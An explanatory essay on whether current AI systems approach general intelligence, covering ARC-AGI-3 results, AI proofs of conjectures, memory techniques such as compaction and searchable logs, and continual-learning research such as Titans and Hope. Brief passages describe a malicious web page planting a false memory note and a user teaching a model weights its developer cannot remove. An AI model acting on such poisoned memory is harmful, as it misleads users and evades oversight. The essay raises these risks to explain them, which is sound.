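These are good reasons, and ARC Prize says it warned at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. But earlier in the year it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called its data on human testers "the receipt". That data can no longer support the case against AGI. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and that requirement is still unmet, with a best score of 81.2%. It is also preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

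### Proofs of open problems

Open conjectures in mathematics provide a test without one of these limits. Nobody knows in advance whether a conjecture is true, whereas ARC's designers know that every game has a solution because at least two people have found it. When an AI system proves a conjecture, the proof is evidence only about that system.

The clearest case for a released model is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits it with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected no matter which single line is removed, one can choose a set of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. Yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, and couldn't work out most of its small puzzle games without help from its harness. Skill at mathematical reasoning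 evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploring something unfamiliar.

Claude Fable 5.2, also a released model, took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, so this wasn't a discovery, but it required a very long chain of reasoning in which the computer would reject any gap. Anthropic also credits the model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes.

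The most famous result is harder to use as evidence about a particular model. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, while working with Claude, but Faisal doesn't specify which version. The proof shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, which isn't enough to establish premise 2, because that premise is about the AI's own reasoning. The problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is that an internal model found it.

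The proofs are consistent with the claim that AI reasoning depends on knowledge and on answers that software can check, because mathematics has a huge literature and strict rules for what counts as a proof. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger challenge to that claim, since the model had no knowledge of the particular games. But in those games, the next level appears as soon as the player gets the answer right. Someone deciding whether to close a struggling shop may not know even years later whether the decision was correct.

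## How do they remember what no longer fits in the context window?

An ARC-AGI-3 game usually ends within a few hundred moves, but a job can depend on something that happened days or months ago. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant on Monday that a customer, Harlow, has moved, so its invoices should go to Leeds, not the London address in the database. On Friday, the user asks the assistant to send Harlow's latest invoice. The model's weights are the same on both days, so the correction has to be stored somewhere else. It could be kept in a longer context window, a compacted summary, the model's notes, a searchable record or saved reasoning, but it can be lost in any of these.

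### Longer windows

The simplest solution is to keep the whole conversation in the window. This works until the window fills, provided the model can find what it needs, and Astra is very good at this. OpenAI reports that on an eight-needle test, which hides eight items in a long input, Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, roughly the length of eight novels, which few people could match after a single reading.

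Using the information is harder than finding it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns developers that response quality falls as a conversation grows. The technology site TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on long-context reasoning in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. A model might answer correctly when asked where Harlow's office is, but still use the London address when asked only to send an invoice. If the user starts a new conversation on Friday, the context window starts out empty.

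### Compaction

OpenAI's automatic version of compaction has three steps:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens.
2. When the conversation crosses the threshold, OpenAI's server condenses the earlier material into an encrypted item.
3. The server removes the earlier material from the window, and the model continues from the encrypted item.

OpenAI describes the item as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so the user can't check whether it contains the Leeds address. In another version, developers request the compaction themselves. According to documentation that a developer posted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, this version keeps all the user's messages word for word. The correction would then be kept, but the model's replies and search results would go into the encrypted item, and a list of the invoices it had already redirected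 might be lost.

Anthropic's version has Claude write a summary, and developers can choose to keep the last few turns word for word. If the default summary drops something needed in a later turn, Anthropic suggests that developers write their own instructions. Its guide *Context editing* explains how to delete old tool results or reasoning by rule, without a summary.

All these methods have to select what to keep before it is clear what will be needed later. If Monday's work were summarized as "Updated Harlow's billing details", the summary would be accurate but useless for addressing the invoice on Friday, because it leaves out the details themselves.

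### Notes and search

An AI model can keep notes that outlast the conversation. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an assistant with two kinds of notes. One is a file of lasting facts, which the assistant or a person maintains. The other is a daily log, which software writes automatically and deletes after 50 days. To retrieve something from either, the assistant calls a search tool, which puts the matching entries into its context window.

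The daily log would still exist on Friday, but some systems have only the notes that the model chooses to write. The British government's AI Security Institute offers a testing tool with a setting that warns a model to save important content before compaction, which suggests that models don't always do this unprompted.

Even a perfect note is useless if the model doesn't look for it. *SemaClaw*'s assistant decides when to search, and a model that already has an address from the database has no obvious reason to. A person in the same position might vaguely remember hearing something about Harlow, which would prompt them to check.

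The search may also return both addresses, and the model then has to use the newer one. Suppose it has to write the correction down, search for it, choose it over the old address and act on it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the invoice goes to Leeds only about 81% of the time.

### Saved reasoning

A model's private reasoning often contains more than its reply. On Monday, the model may have worked out that Harlow's refunds should go to Leeds too, but replied only "Done". If the software discards the reasoning, that conclusion disappears with it.

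OpenAI found this problem in July when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many tokens produced. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so better memory closed most of the gap.

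Saved reasoning belongs to a particular conversation, so it wouldn't help in a new one. It can also stop working if the conversation changes. Anthropic warns that some of its models can no longer use the reasoning saved with the remaining messages if developers replace the older ones with a summary of their own.

### What the harness comparison shows

ARC Prize's tests of Astra show most clearly how much these layers matter, because the weights and the hidden games did not change. ARC Prize ran the standard harness, which keeps only visible notes, and the provider adapter at six levels of reasoning effort.

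| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Saved state and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. So its low scores in the standard harness came mostly from losing track of what it had already learned, not from an inability to understand the games. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

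The comparison also suggests that Astra's notes left out much of what it needed, even though the standard harness let it write down anything. This counts somewhat against Brockman's view that it hardly matters whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad. A scratchpad has to contain the right information, and even Astra often failed to identify what to record.

However, the comparison can't show which part of the adapter raised the score. The adapter both keeps the reasoning and changes what happens to old messages, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score with only one of these changes. With effort set to none (the top row), a model should produce little or no private reasoning to save, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. This suggests that keeping a better record of the game mattered a great deal, at least at that setting. The saved state is opaque, so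 nobody outside OpenAI can read it to confirm this.

The comparison also doesn't measure memory from one day to the next. The adapter helps Astra remember the beginning of a game when it reaches the end, which is like remembering Monday morning's correction on Monday afternoon.

### Searching the whole history

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records everything, which avoids the difficulty of knowing what to write down. Faisal reports that the approach won first prize in ARC Prize 2026's paper competition. After every move, the harness logs the move's number, the level, the score, the model's summarised plan, the action and the resulting board. It never condenses or deletes anything in the log. The model searches the log by writing code, for example to list every move that changed the score. In one game, the model wrote its theory of the rules as a program,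 replayed the logged moves through it, and corrected a rule where the predicted boards didn't match the real ones.

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.6% when it could use more moves. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and two of the models Fox and colleagues tested came out after ARC-AGI-3. But comparing the same model with and without the log avoids both problems.

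Fox and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than without the log. Letting it search for text patterns raised the score to 27.2%, and letting it run Python code raised it to 38.3%. Letting it write and edit its own files added only another 2.9 points. When the harness deleted those files after every call, the score hardly changed, whereas without the log, deleting them lowered it by about four points. The full record therefore helped little until the model could search it well, and after that the model's own notes added little.

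A good record also made a long window less important. Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which compaction began from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. The model with the log scored 44.3%, within the margin of error of its usual score, while the model without the log got steadily worse.

They also tested memory across separate attempts at NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five times in a row and could keep its files between attempts. The progress score estimates how often human players who get equally far go on to win. GPT-5.6 was only slightly better with the log on the first attempt, but after five attempts its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without. The agent improved from experience with no change to the model's weights. However, all five attempts used the same random seed, which determines how the game generates its dungeon, so some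 of the gain may have come from remembering a particular dungeon.

A complete log would contain Monday's correction, so the only remaining risk is that the model fails to find it. A search for "Harlow" would find it if the user had mentioned the name. If the user had instead said "that client has moved north", the model would have to use a different search, and something would first have to prompt it to search.

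### Tests across many sessions

Many tests of long-term memory are too short to test it in the newest models. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the conversation histories in LongMemEval, a 2025 benchmark, are about 115,000 tokens long. Astra's context window could hold eight of them, so Astra could score well without any memory beyond the window. BEAM, another 2025 benchmark, goes up to 10 million tokens, too many for a million-token window.

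Most of these tests ask questions about past conversations. Answering a question is easier than remembering something at the right moment, because the question prompts the search. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a test closer to the invoice problem. It checks what an agent has done, and its hard tasks require the agent to act on the latest version of a fact that has changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, which also requires a model to combine information from several sessions without using outdated facts. The paper compares models that read the whole history with six memory systems, but all six use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to answer, so their results are a poor guide to what a memory system could do with Astra.

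Other tests cover what an agent learns from experience instead of facts about a user. LongMemEval-V2 tests what an agent should have learned from using websites, such as which steps a task needs and which errors recur. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures whether knowledge from earlier tasks improves the results of later professional ones, which is closer to what an employer would care about. It lets each harness select what to keep. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) concludes that agents with high scores on existing benchmarks often fail to adapt over the long term or reuse skills.

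Human baselines are hard to define for such tests. A person recalling a year of conversations would do badly on exact details unaided, but much better with a searchable transcript. To assess the claim that AI is near general intelligence, the most relevant comparison would be with a human assistant who was present for all the conversations and could take notes, because that is how people work.

### Is it remembering?

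Suppose the invoice does go to Leeds because the model found its note. One view is that the model remembered. The other is that it can't form new memories and the note made up for that.

The best philosophical case for calling it memory comes from a 1998 thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) retells. Two people are going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her.

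They didn't think every notebook would count. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) says Otto's counts because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at its contents and automatically trusts what it says. An AI system could meet all these conditions, depending on its harness. *SemaClaw*'s assistant may fail the second condition, since it can act without searching its memory. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an organised file store is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if it consults the store. To encourage trust, *Use and Disuse* (2026) tells the model in its instructions, "You did that work and you wrote that memory". Automatic trust is risky, though, because if a malicious web page planted a false note, it would mislead the model in later sessions too.

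Experimental evidence also suggests that notes can work better than training. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) had a model control a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A "teacher" version of the model looked up lessons and pictures from its own past attempts. Tu then trained several copies of the model on the teacher's attempts. Copies trained on what the teacher did with its lessons succeeded only one percentage point more often than copies trained on its actions alone. Giving one trained copy access to the lessons, without further training, raised its success rate by 34 percentage points. Tu suggests that training taught the copies a correction that was right on average, while the lessons supplied the correction each situation needed.

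The result is striking because reaching for something seems like a skill that should be in the weights. But it covers only one simple task and one training method. The benefit on a harder task was six points, which could have been chance. Tu also acknowledges that the test of training was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect from it.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make the strongest opposing case in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare an agent's notes to a diary. A lesson in a diary helps only if its owner opens it at the right moment, whereas a lesson someone has absorbed is available everywhere. They call an agent that relies on notes a "frozen novice" because it starts every session with the same weights, however many notes it has. They argue that human expertise is more than a larger store of examples. Physics students tend to group problems by appearance,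 such as those with a ramp, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy.

They also prove a theorem about how many stored examples an agent needs. Suppose a company offers 100 kinds of discount and has its own rule for combining any two, so there are *N* = 4,950 pairs. An agent has worked examples of *n* pairs in its notes and gets all of those right. On the other pairs, it can reason from the examples it retrieves, and gets a fraction *a* of them right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

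*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*

If *a* is 50% and the company wants 90% accuracy, the agent needs examples of at least 80% of the pairs, or 3,960. A suitable system that learned the rule in its weights could need far fewer examples, because the number would depend on how complicated the rule was rather than on the number of pairs.

The theorem is correct, but its importance depends on *a*. If the agent can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples and get 90% of new pairs right, it doesn't need the other examples, and the advantage of changing the weights disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody has tested their proposal on a leading model with equal computing power. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, which suggests that *a* can be high, at least in small games with exact rules. Once it has worked out a rule,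 it can write down the rule instead of the examples.

*RPMem* (2026) also supports Xu and colleagues. It describes a system that stores what it learns about a user in parameters, numbers that act like weights, instead of text. On tests covering many sessions, the system beat the same models by 6 to 20 points, even when they had the user's full history in the context window. If text could do everything that weights can, having the full history should have been enough. These tests mostly concern users' preferences, which may be easier to absorb from many small hints than to state in a note.

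The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Otto is compensating for a damaged memory and also, if Clark and Chalmers are right, remembering. The definition of AGI that Khoja and Hiscott use is stricter, and GPT-5 scored zero under it for storing long-term memories. That seems too strict for a fact such as Harlow's address, because a person who checks a notebook and sends the invoice to the right office has done the job. Xu and colleagues have a stronger case when a lesson should affect work that nobody has connected with it. If three customers in a row complain that an assistant's emails are too blunt, a good employee starts writing differently to everyone. An AI assistant might have a perfect record of all three complaints but never check it when writing to a fourth customer.

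## Can a model keep learning by changing its own weights?

Changing the weights could fix the blunt emails, because a model uses its weights in everything it writes. The lesson from the three complaints would then affect the email to the fourth customer without the model having to search its notes. But the model also uses those weights for arithmetic, Portuguese and everything else it can do, so a change that improves its emails may make something else worse. Google researchers have tried to reduce this problem by letting different weights change at different speeds. Their method works in small experiments, but they are still a long way from showing that a model at Astra's scale can keep learning.

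### How new learning erases old

Suppose a café predicts the price of an order using a model with two weights, one for a sandwich and one for soup. Its training orders all included both, which cost £10 together, and training set each weight to 5. The café then trains the model on orders for a sandwich alone, which cost £7. The sandwich weight rises to 7, but the soup weight stays at 5 because none of the new orders includes soup. The model now predicts £12 for a sandwich and soup, where it used to predict the correct price of £10.

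Weights of 7 and 3 would have given the right price for both orders, so the model could have kept the old fact while learning the new one. But nothing in the new examples pushed the soup weight down to 3. A language model has billions of weights, and each contributes a little to many abilities. This makes it much harder to predict what a change will damage, so this kind of loss, called catastrophic forgetting, is hard to prevent.

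The obvious remedy is to train on old and new examples together, which would lead the café's model to 7 and 3. This requires someone to keep the old examples and repeat much of the training, which isn't always practical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that use sensor data to help Bosch decide when machines need maintenance. Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and the machines produced too much data to store and retrain on repeatedly. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the new data. Continual learning can therefore already be worth money in a narrow system, where the developer knows exactly which old abilities to protect, but the developer of a general model can't list all the abilities that need protecting.

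Forgetting is one of several reasons developers normally freeze a model's weights before release. A company can process many customers' requests together if they all use the same weights, and storing separate weights for each customer would take far more memory. Developers also test a model before release, and the results apply only to the weights they tested.

### Titans: a memory that changes with surprise

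One compromise is to freeze most of the model and let a small part change. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), the part that changes is a small neural network that acts as a memory. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text, while the memory stores information from earlier text. The design is based on the observation that people tend to remember events that violate their expectations.

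The memory stores pairs of vectors. A key represents what to look something up by, such as "Harlow's office", and a value represents what to find there, such as "Leeds". For each new token *x*, the model calculates a key *k* and a value *v*, then measures how far the memory's output for that key is from the value:

loss = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The gradient of this loss, written ∇ℓ, gives the direction and size of the change that the memory needs. Behrouz and his co-authors call it surprise, because it is large when the new pair differs from what the memory already holds. The memory then changes as follows:

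*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − αₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

Here θ determines how strongly the new surprise changes the memory, η how much of the previous change carries over, and α how much the memory fades. The model calculates all three from the input.

Suppose the memory *M* is a single number that starts at 0, its output is *M* × *k*, and the same pair, *k* = 1 and *v* = 8, arrives three times. Suppose also that θ is 0.25 and, for now, the other two are 0. The gradient is 2(*M* − 8), which is −16 at first, so *M* rises by 4. The second time, the gradient is −8 and *M* rises by 2. The third time, *M* rises by 1, to 7. The changes become smaller as the pair becomes less surprising.

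The carry-over term η helps the model store information that follows something surprising, even if that information isn't surprising in itself. If a message announces that a bridge has closed, the date and the diversion that come next may also be worth storing. The decay term α makes room for new material. If α is 0.01 and nothing refreshes a stored item, about 37% of it remains after 100 tokens.

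Behrouz and his co-authors tested versions with 170 million to 760 million weights and reported that Titans beat standard models with the same context window and scaled to inputs of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), an independent study, reported less success in getting Titans to learn. Google had released no code, so the team built its own small version and had to guess several details. The memory did help. In a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, it raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an older model without such a memory still did slightly better.

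Di Nepi and his colleagues then froze everything except the memory, which they trained on new text. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the text, then slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen parts couldn't use what the memory had learned. The result suggests that adding a changeable memory to a frozen model may not be enough, but it isn't a refutation, because their version was small and didn't match the original's scores on another task.

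The way people use such memories also limits them. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a later memory of this kind, acknowledges that learning and skills typically don't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. The weights do change before the memory is cleared, but the result is more like a very long context window than an employee who has learned the job.

### Nested Learning: levels that change at different rates

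For learning to last, information has to move from the fast memory into slower weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones. In the paper's terms, a standard model has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change during use.

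"Nested Learning" proposes treating a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own data and update rate. Ordinary training is the slowest level and learns from the entire training set, while attention is the fastest and learns from the current conversation. This view doesn't require a sharp line between training and use, so researchers can add levels that update at speeds in between.

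Their continuum memory system does this by replacing the single feedforward block with a chain of blocks. Every token passes through all of them, but each block has its own schedule. A block with weights θ that updates every *C* tokens changes like this:

θ(new) = θ(old) − Σ ηₜ*g*ₜ, summed over the last *C* tokens

Here *g*ₜ is the error signal from token *t* and ηₜ is the learning rate. The block stays the same between updates. A standard model is the special case with one block that never updates during use.

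Suppose a model has three blocks, which update every one, two and four chunks of text respectively, and one weight in each block starts at 0. The first chunk contains a one-off request that pushes the weight up by 3, and the second cancels the request and pushes it back down by 3. The third and fourth chunks each push it up by 1, because they contain something that keeps recurring. The fifth is about another subject and pushes it down by 2. For simplicity, each push is the same for all three blocks.

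| After chunk | Fast block | Middle block | Slow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The cancelled request never changes the middle and slow blocks, because the two pushes add up to zero before either block updates. After the fifth chunk, the fast block has lost the recurring lesson, but the other two still hold it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that knowledge can then return from the slower blocks to the fast one, because training connects the blocks' starting weights.

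If the new subject in the example continued for long enough, the middle block would change, and eventually the slow one would too. Updating blocks at different speeds delays forgetting and filters out passing noise, but a network of fixed size must still lose some of what it has learned when it takes in enough new material. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general".

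### Hope: a model that changes how it learns

Hope is the model they built on these ideas. Each token first passes through a modified version of Titans and then through the continuum memory system. In the original Titans, training fixes the rules for calculating the keys, the values, the learning rate and the decay. In Hope, each of these rules is itself a small memory that changes during use, so the model can alter how it learns as well as what it has stored. Each memory *M* changes by the same formula:

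*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁(αₜ*I* − ηₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) − ηₜ∇*L*

α is now the share of the memory that stays, not the share that fades. *I* is the identity matrix, and multiplying a memory by it leaves the memory unchanged. The term with *k* twice reduces whatever the memory already holds under the current key, so that a new value isn't simply added to an old one. This matters in text because neighbouring tokens are often closely related. *L* is the loss, as in Titans, except that each memory generates its own target value.

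A system that sets its own learning rate can easily go wrong, because a bad update can make the next one worse. When Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to images in *VisionHOPE*, training was unstable until they limited the size of each step. They proved that with these limits the updates can't amplify the stored memory. The resulting model was competitive on standard tests of recognising images and the objects in them. But its changes to itself last only while it processes a single image, so it doesn't accumulate experience across images.

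### What Hope's experiments found

Behrouz and colleagues trained two versions of Hope from scratch, one with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They compared it with ten other designs trained the same way. The scores below are averages over eight tests of language and common sense, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story.

| Model | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
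|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ (standard design) | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

Hope came first at both sizes, and its lead over the standard design grew from about two points to nearly five. That is encouraging, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these tests don't measure continual learning. Removing the continuum memory system lowered the score from 58.1% to 57.3%, while keeping the rule that produces the values fixed lowered it by three points. On this kind of test, the model's ability to modify its own learning apparently mattered more than the continuum memory system's extra speeds.

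The standard design was still better than Hope at recalling exact details. In one test that hid several items in 16,000 tokens of text, the standard design scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. A variant of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the loss came from replacing attention, not from the continuum memory system. A practical system would probably need both ordinary attention and continuum memory.

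To test forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues took two existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, gave their feedforward blocks different update speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories a few at a time. In one test, the categories were 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. The modified models did better than the same models without different update speeds, and better than two established methods for limiting forgetting.

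A second test is closer to what people mean by continual learning. Models learned to translate from two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, first separately and then one after the other. After learning them in sequence, an ordinary model did almost as badly as it had before seeing the material. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately. This is the best evidence that the different speeds work as intended. But it comes from one experiment with two languages, whereas an employee learns hundreds of skills over several years.

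Independent reproductions have been much smaller. *HOPE*, by the developer smallhours19, notes that no official code or weights exist and describes a version with 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth the size of the larger Hope. Its three blocks update every one, two and four chunks of 512 bytes, as in the example above. In 40 trials it predicted a hidden item better than a control did, even after 6,600 bytes of text, three times the length of its training passages. *Nested Learning Reproduction*, by kmccleary3301, offers another open version, with automated checks that the update rules work as described. These projects make it more credible that the mechanism works, but they don't test whether the published scores can be reproduced.

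They also support what Peng and colleagues found about instability. smallhours19 had to add safeguards that the original paper doesn't mention, and the stable setting in kmccleary3301's version stops training signals from passing through the updates made during use. If a model with 30 million weights needs these precautions, a very large one may need more.

So a frontier version would need several things that nobody has yet demonstrated together. The Hope models handle only text, and VisionHOPE handles only images. Neither has had the long reinforcement learning that taught models like Astra to reason, and it's unclear how well that training would work if the weights kept changing afterwards. Hope might scale up smoothly, as the standard design did, but the largest versions tested so far have 1.3 billion weights for the full model and 8 billion for the adapted one.

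### Other ways to keep learning

Test-time training changes a model's weights for one task only. Given three worked examples of a puzzle, the system trains briefly on them, answers the question and then restores the original weights. Restoring them prevents lasting damage but also discards what the system learned. Behrouz and colleagues therefore classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, even though the weights change.

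Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to add new knowledge without disturbing the old. The model has a very large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any input. When it learns something new, training changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for the new material and rarely for other material. In the café's model, the two orders conflicted because both used the sandwich weight, and separate slots would have avoided this. The method seems well suited to facts, such as Harlow's new address. It is less clearly suited to a politer writing style, which should affect nearly everything the model writes.

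Another approach copies what the brain does during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues describe two stages in how humans form memories. The first stabilises a new memory soon after the event, and the second replays it during sleep and gradually transfers it to longer-term storage. Hope imitates only the first stage, though the researchers think the second is at least as important. An AI version could collect the day's experience in notes and train on it overnight, mixed with older material. This is close to Legg's suggestion for continual learning. The developer could then test the new weights before anyone used them. Deciding what to replay would be difficult, because a mistaken lesson repeated every night would become harder to remove.

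The simplest way to update a model's knowledge is to release a new model, and developers already do this. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and Anthropic released two models within the same few weeks, according to Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). At that pace, a model's general knowledge never has to be very old. But a new release won't reflect how a particular company likes its invoices unless the training data included that company's experience, which many companies would refuse to share.

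Frequent releases may also hide the problem. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, says that people repeatedly decide a new model is AGI, use it for a month or so, and then find that it starts to feel dumb. One possible reason is that users learn the model's weaknesses during that month, while the model learns nothing about them.

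### Does any deployed model learn this way?

Today's memory features mostly work by supplying text to the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that ChatGPT recalls a user's name by looking it up, without changing its weights. A laboratory may have an internal model that learns by changing its weights, but these products aren't evidence of one.

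Some people at the laboratories expected faster progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Yet in September 2026 Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still treated it as an open problem in the conversation with Patel. He said that if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2036, the most likely explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought such a failure unlikely.

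Whether Douglas was right depends partly on what counts as a solution. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make a "prosaic" kind of continual learning quite useful in 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. Another LessWrong essay, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, expects more from changes to the weights and argues that AGI could come sooner than expected if current techniques scale. The first prediction is safer because it only requires existing trends to continue, though better notes help only if the assistant consults them.

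### Reasons for caution

Laboratories might reasonably hold back even if the method worked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that if a system picks up something harmful from a stored document, someone can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably find and change the right weights if the model has learned it there. A malicious user could exploit this by teaching a model something that its developer can't easily find or remove.

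Safety testing would also be harder. A model that passed its tests on Monday may have different weights by Friday, and Monday's results might not apply to it. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* adds that much technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. Overnight updates would help, since the developer could test each version and go back to the previous one if it failed. But the tests would have to be quick enough to repeat with every update, and a harmful change might appear only after many small updates that each looked harmless.

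Privacy is a further concern. In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues mention that networks which memorise their training data raise privacy problems. If one set of weights learned from every customer, one company's confidential information might turn up in a reply to a competitor. Separate weights for each customer would largely prevent this but would be expensive to run. They would also stop one customer's copy from benefiting from what another's had learned, and that shared benefit is one of the main attractions of a machine that learns on the job.

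### How much data does learning take?

Models need far more text than people do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words by the age of 20. Hope's larger version trained on 100 billion tokens, or roughly 75 billion words, about 500 times as many. Hope is a small research model, and leading models train on much more. The comparison is rough because people also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and start with what evolution built into the brain. But these advantages seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in the amount of language.

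The gap also appears in how laboratories teach models particular skills. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories train models in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and that an industry supplies the practice tasks. He wrote that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need. He concluded that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

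The first half of this dilemma is too strong. Even for a model that learned quickly, it would make sense to start with common skills, because teaching Excel once takes less work than having a million copies learn it separately. People go to school for a similar reason. The second half is more convincing, because no developer can prepare a model for the unwritten habits of every workplace.

The usual reply is that models already learn quickly, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in context and not in their weights. On this view, it is misleading to compare a model's whole training with one person's lifetime, because training is more like evolution and childhood combined. The better comparison is between how models and people learn something new afterwards. Nested Learning supports part of this reply, since it treats training and in-context learning as learning at different speeds and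 holds that fast learning works well only when the slow levels have already learned a great deal.

This is a good answer to the complaint that models learn slowly, but it doesn't show that they keep what they learn. The ordinary model in the translation experiment lost most of what it had learned from its context when a second language followed the first. A newer model could probably fit the material for both languages into a million-token context window, but it would have to process it all again in every new conversation.

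## How do they score when every human mental ability is tested?

Lasting learning is only one mental ability. Researchers have mostly tested the others separately, with different models and different groups of people for comparison, so the results are hard to combine. Psychologists assess people with one set of tests that covers everything from vocabulary to reaction time, and in October 2025, 33 researchers proposed doing the same for AI.

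*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI only if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as a well-educated adult's. The paper has 33 authors, including Marcus, who has long doubted that AGI is imminent, and Khoja, who thinks it may be only a few years away, so neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can easily dismiss the definition as the other side's.

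### Ten abilities, ten points each

The definition is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of research into how people's test scores correlate. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but some are mediocre at rotating shapes in their heads. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method, to identify narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, and broad ones, such as visual processing, from these patterns. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow the theory to some extent.

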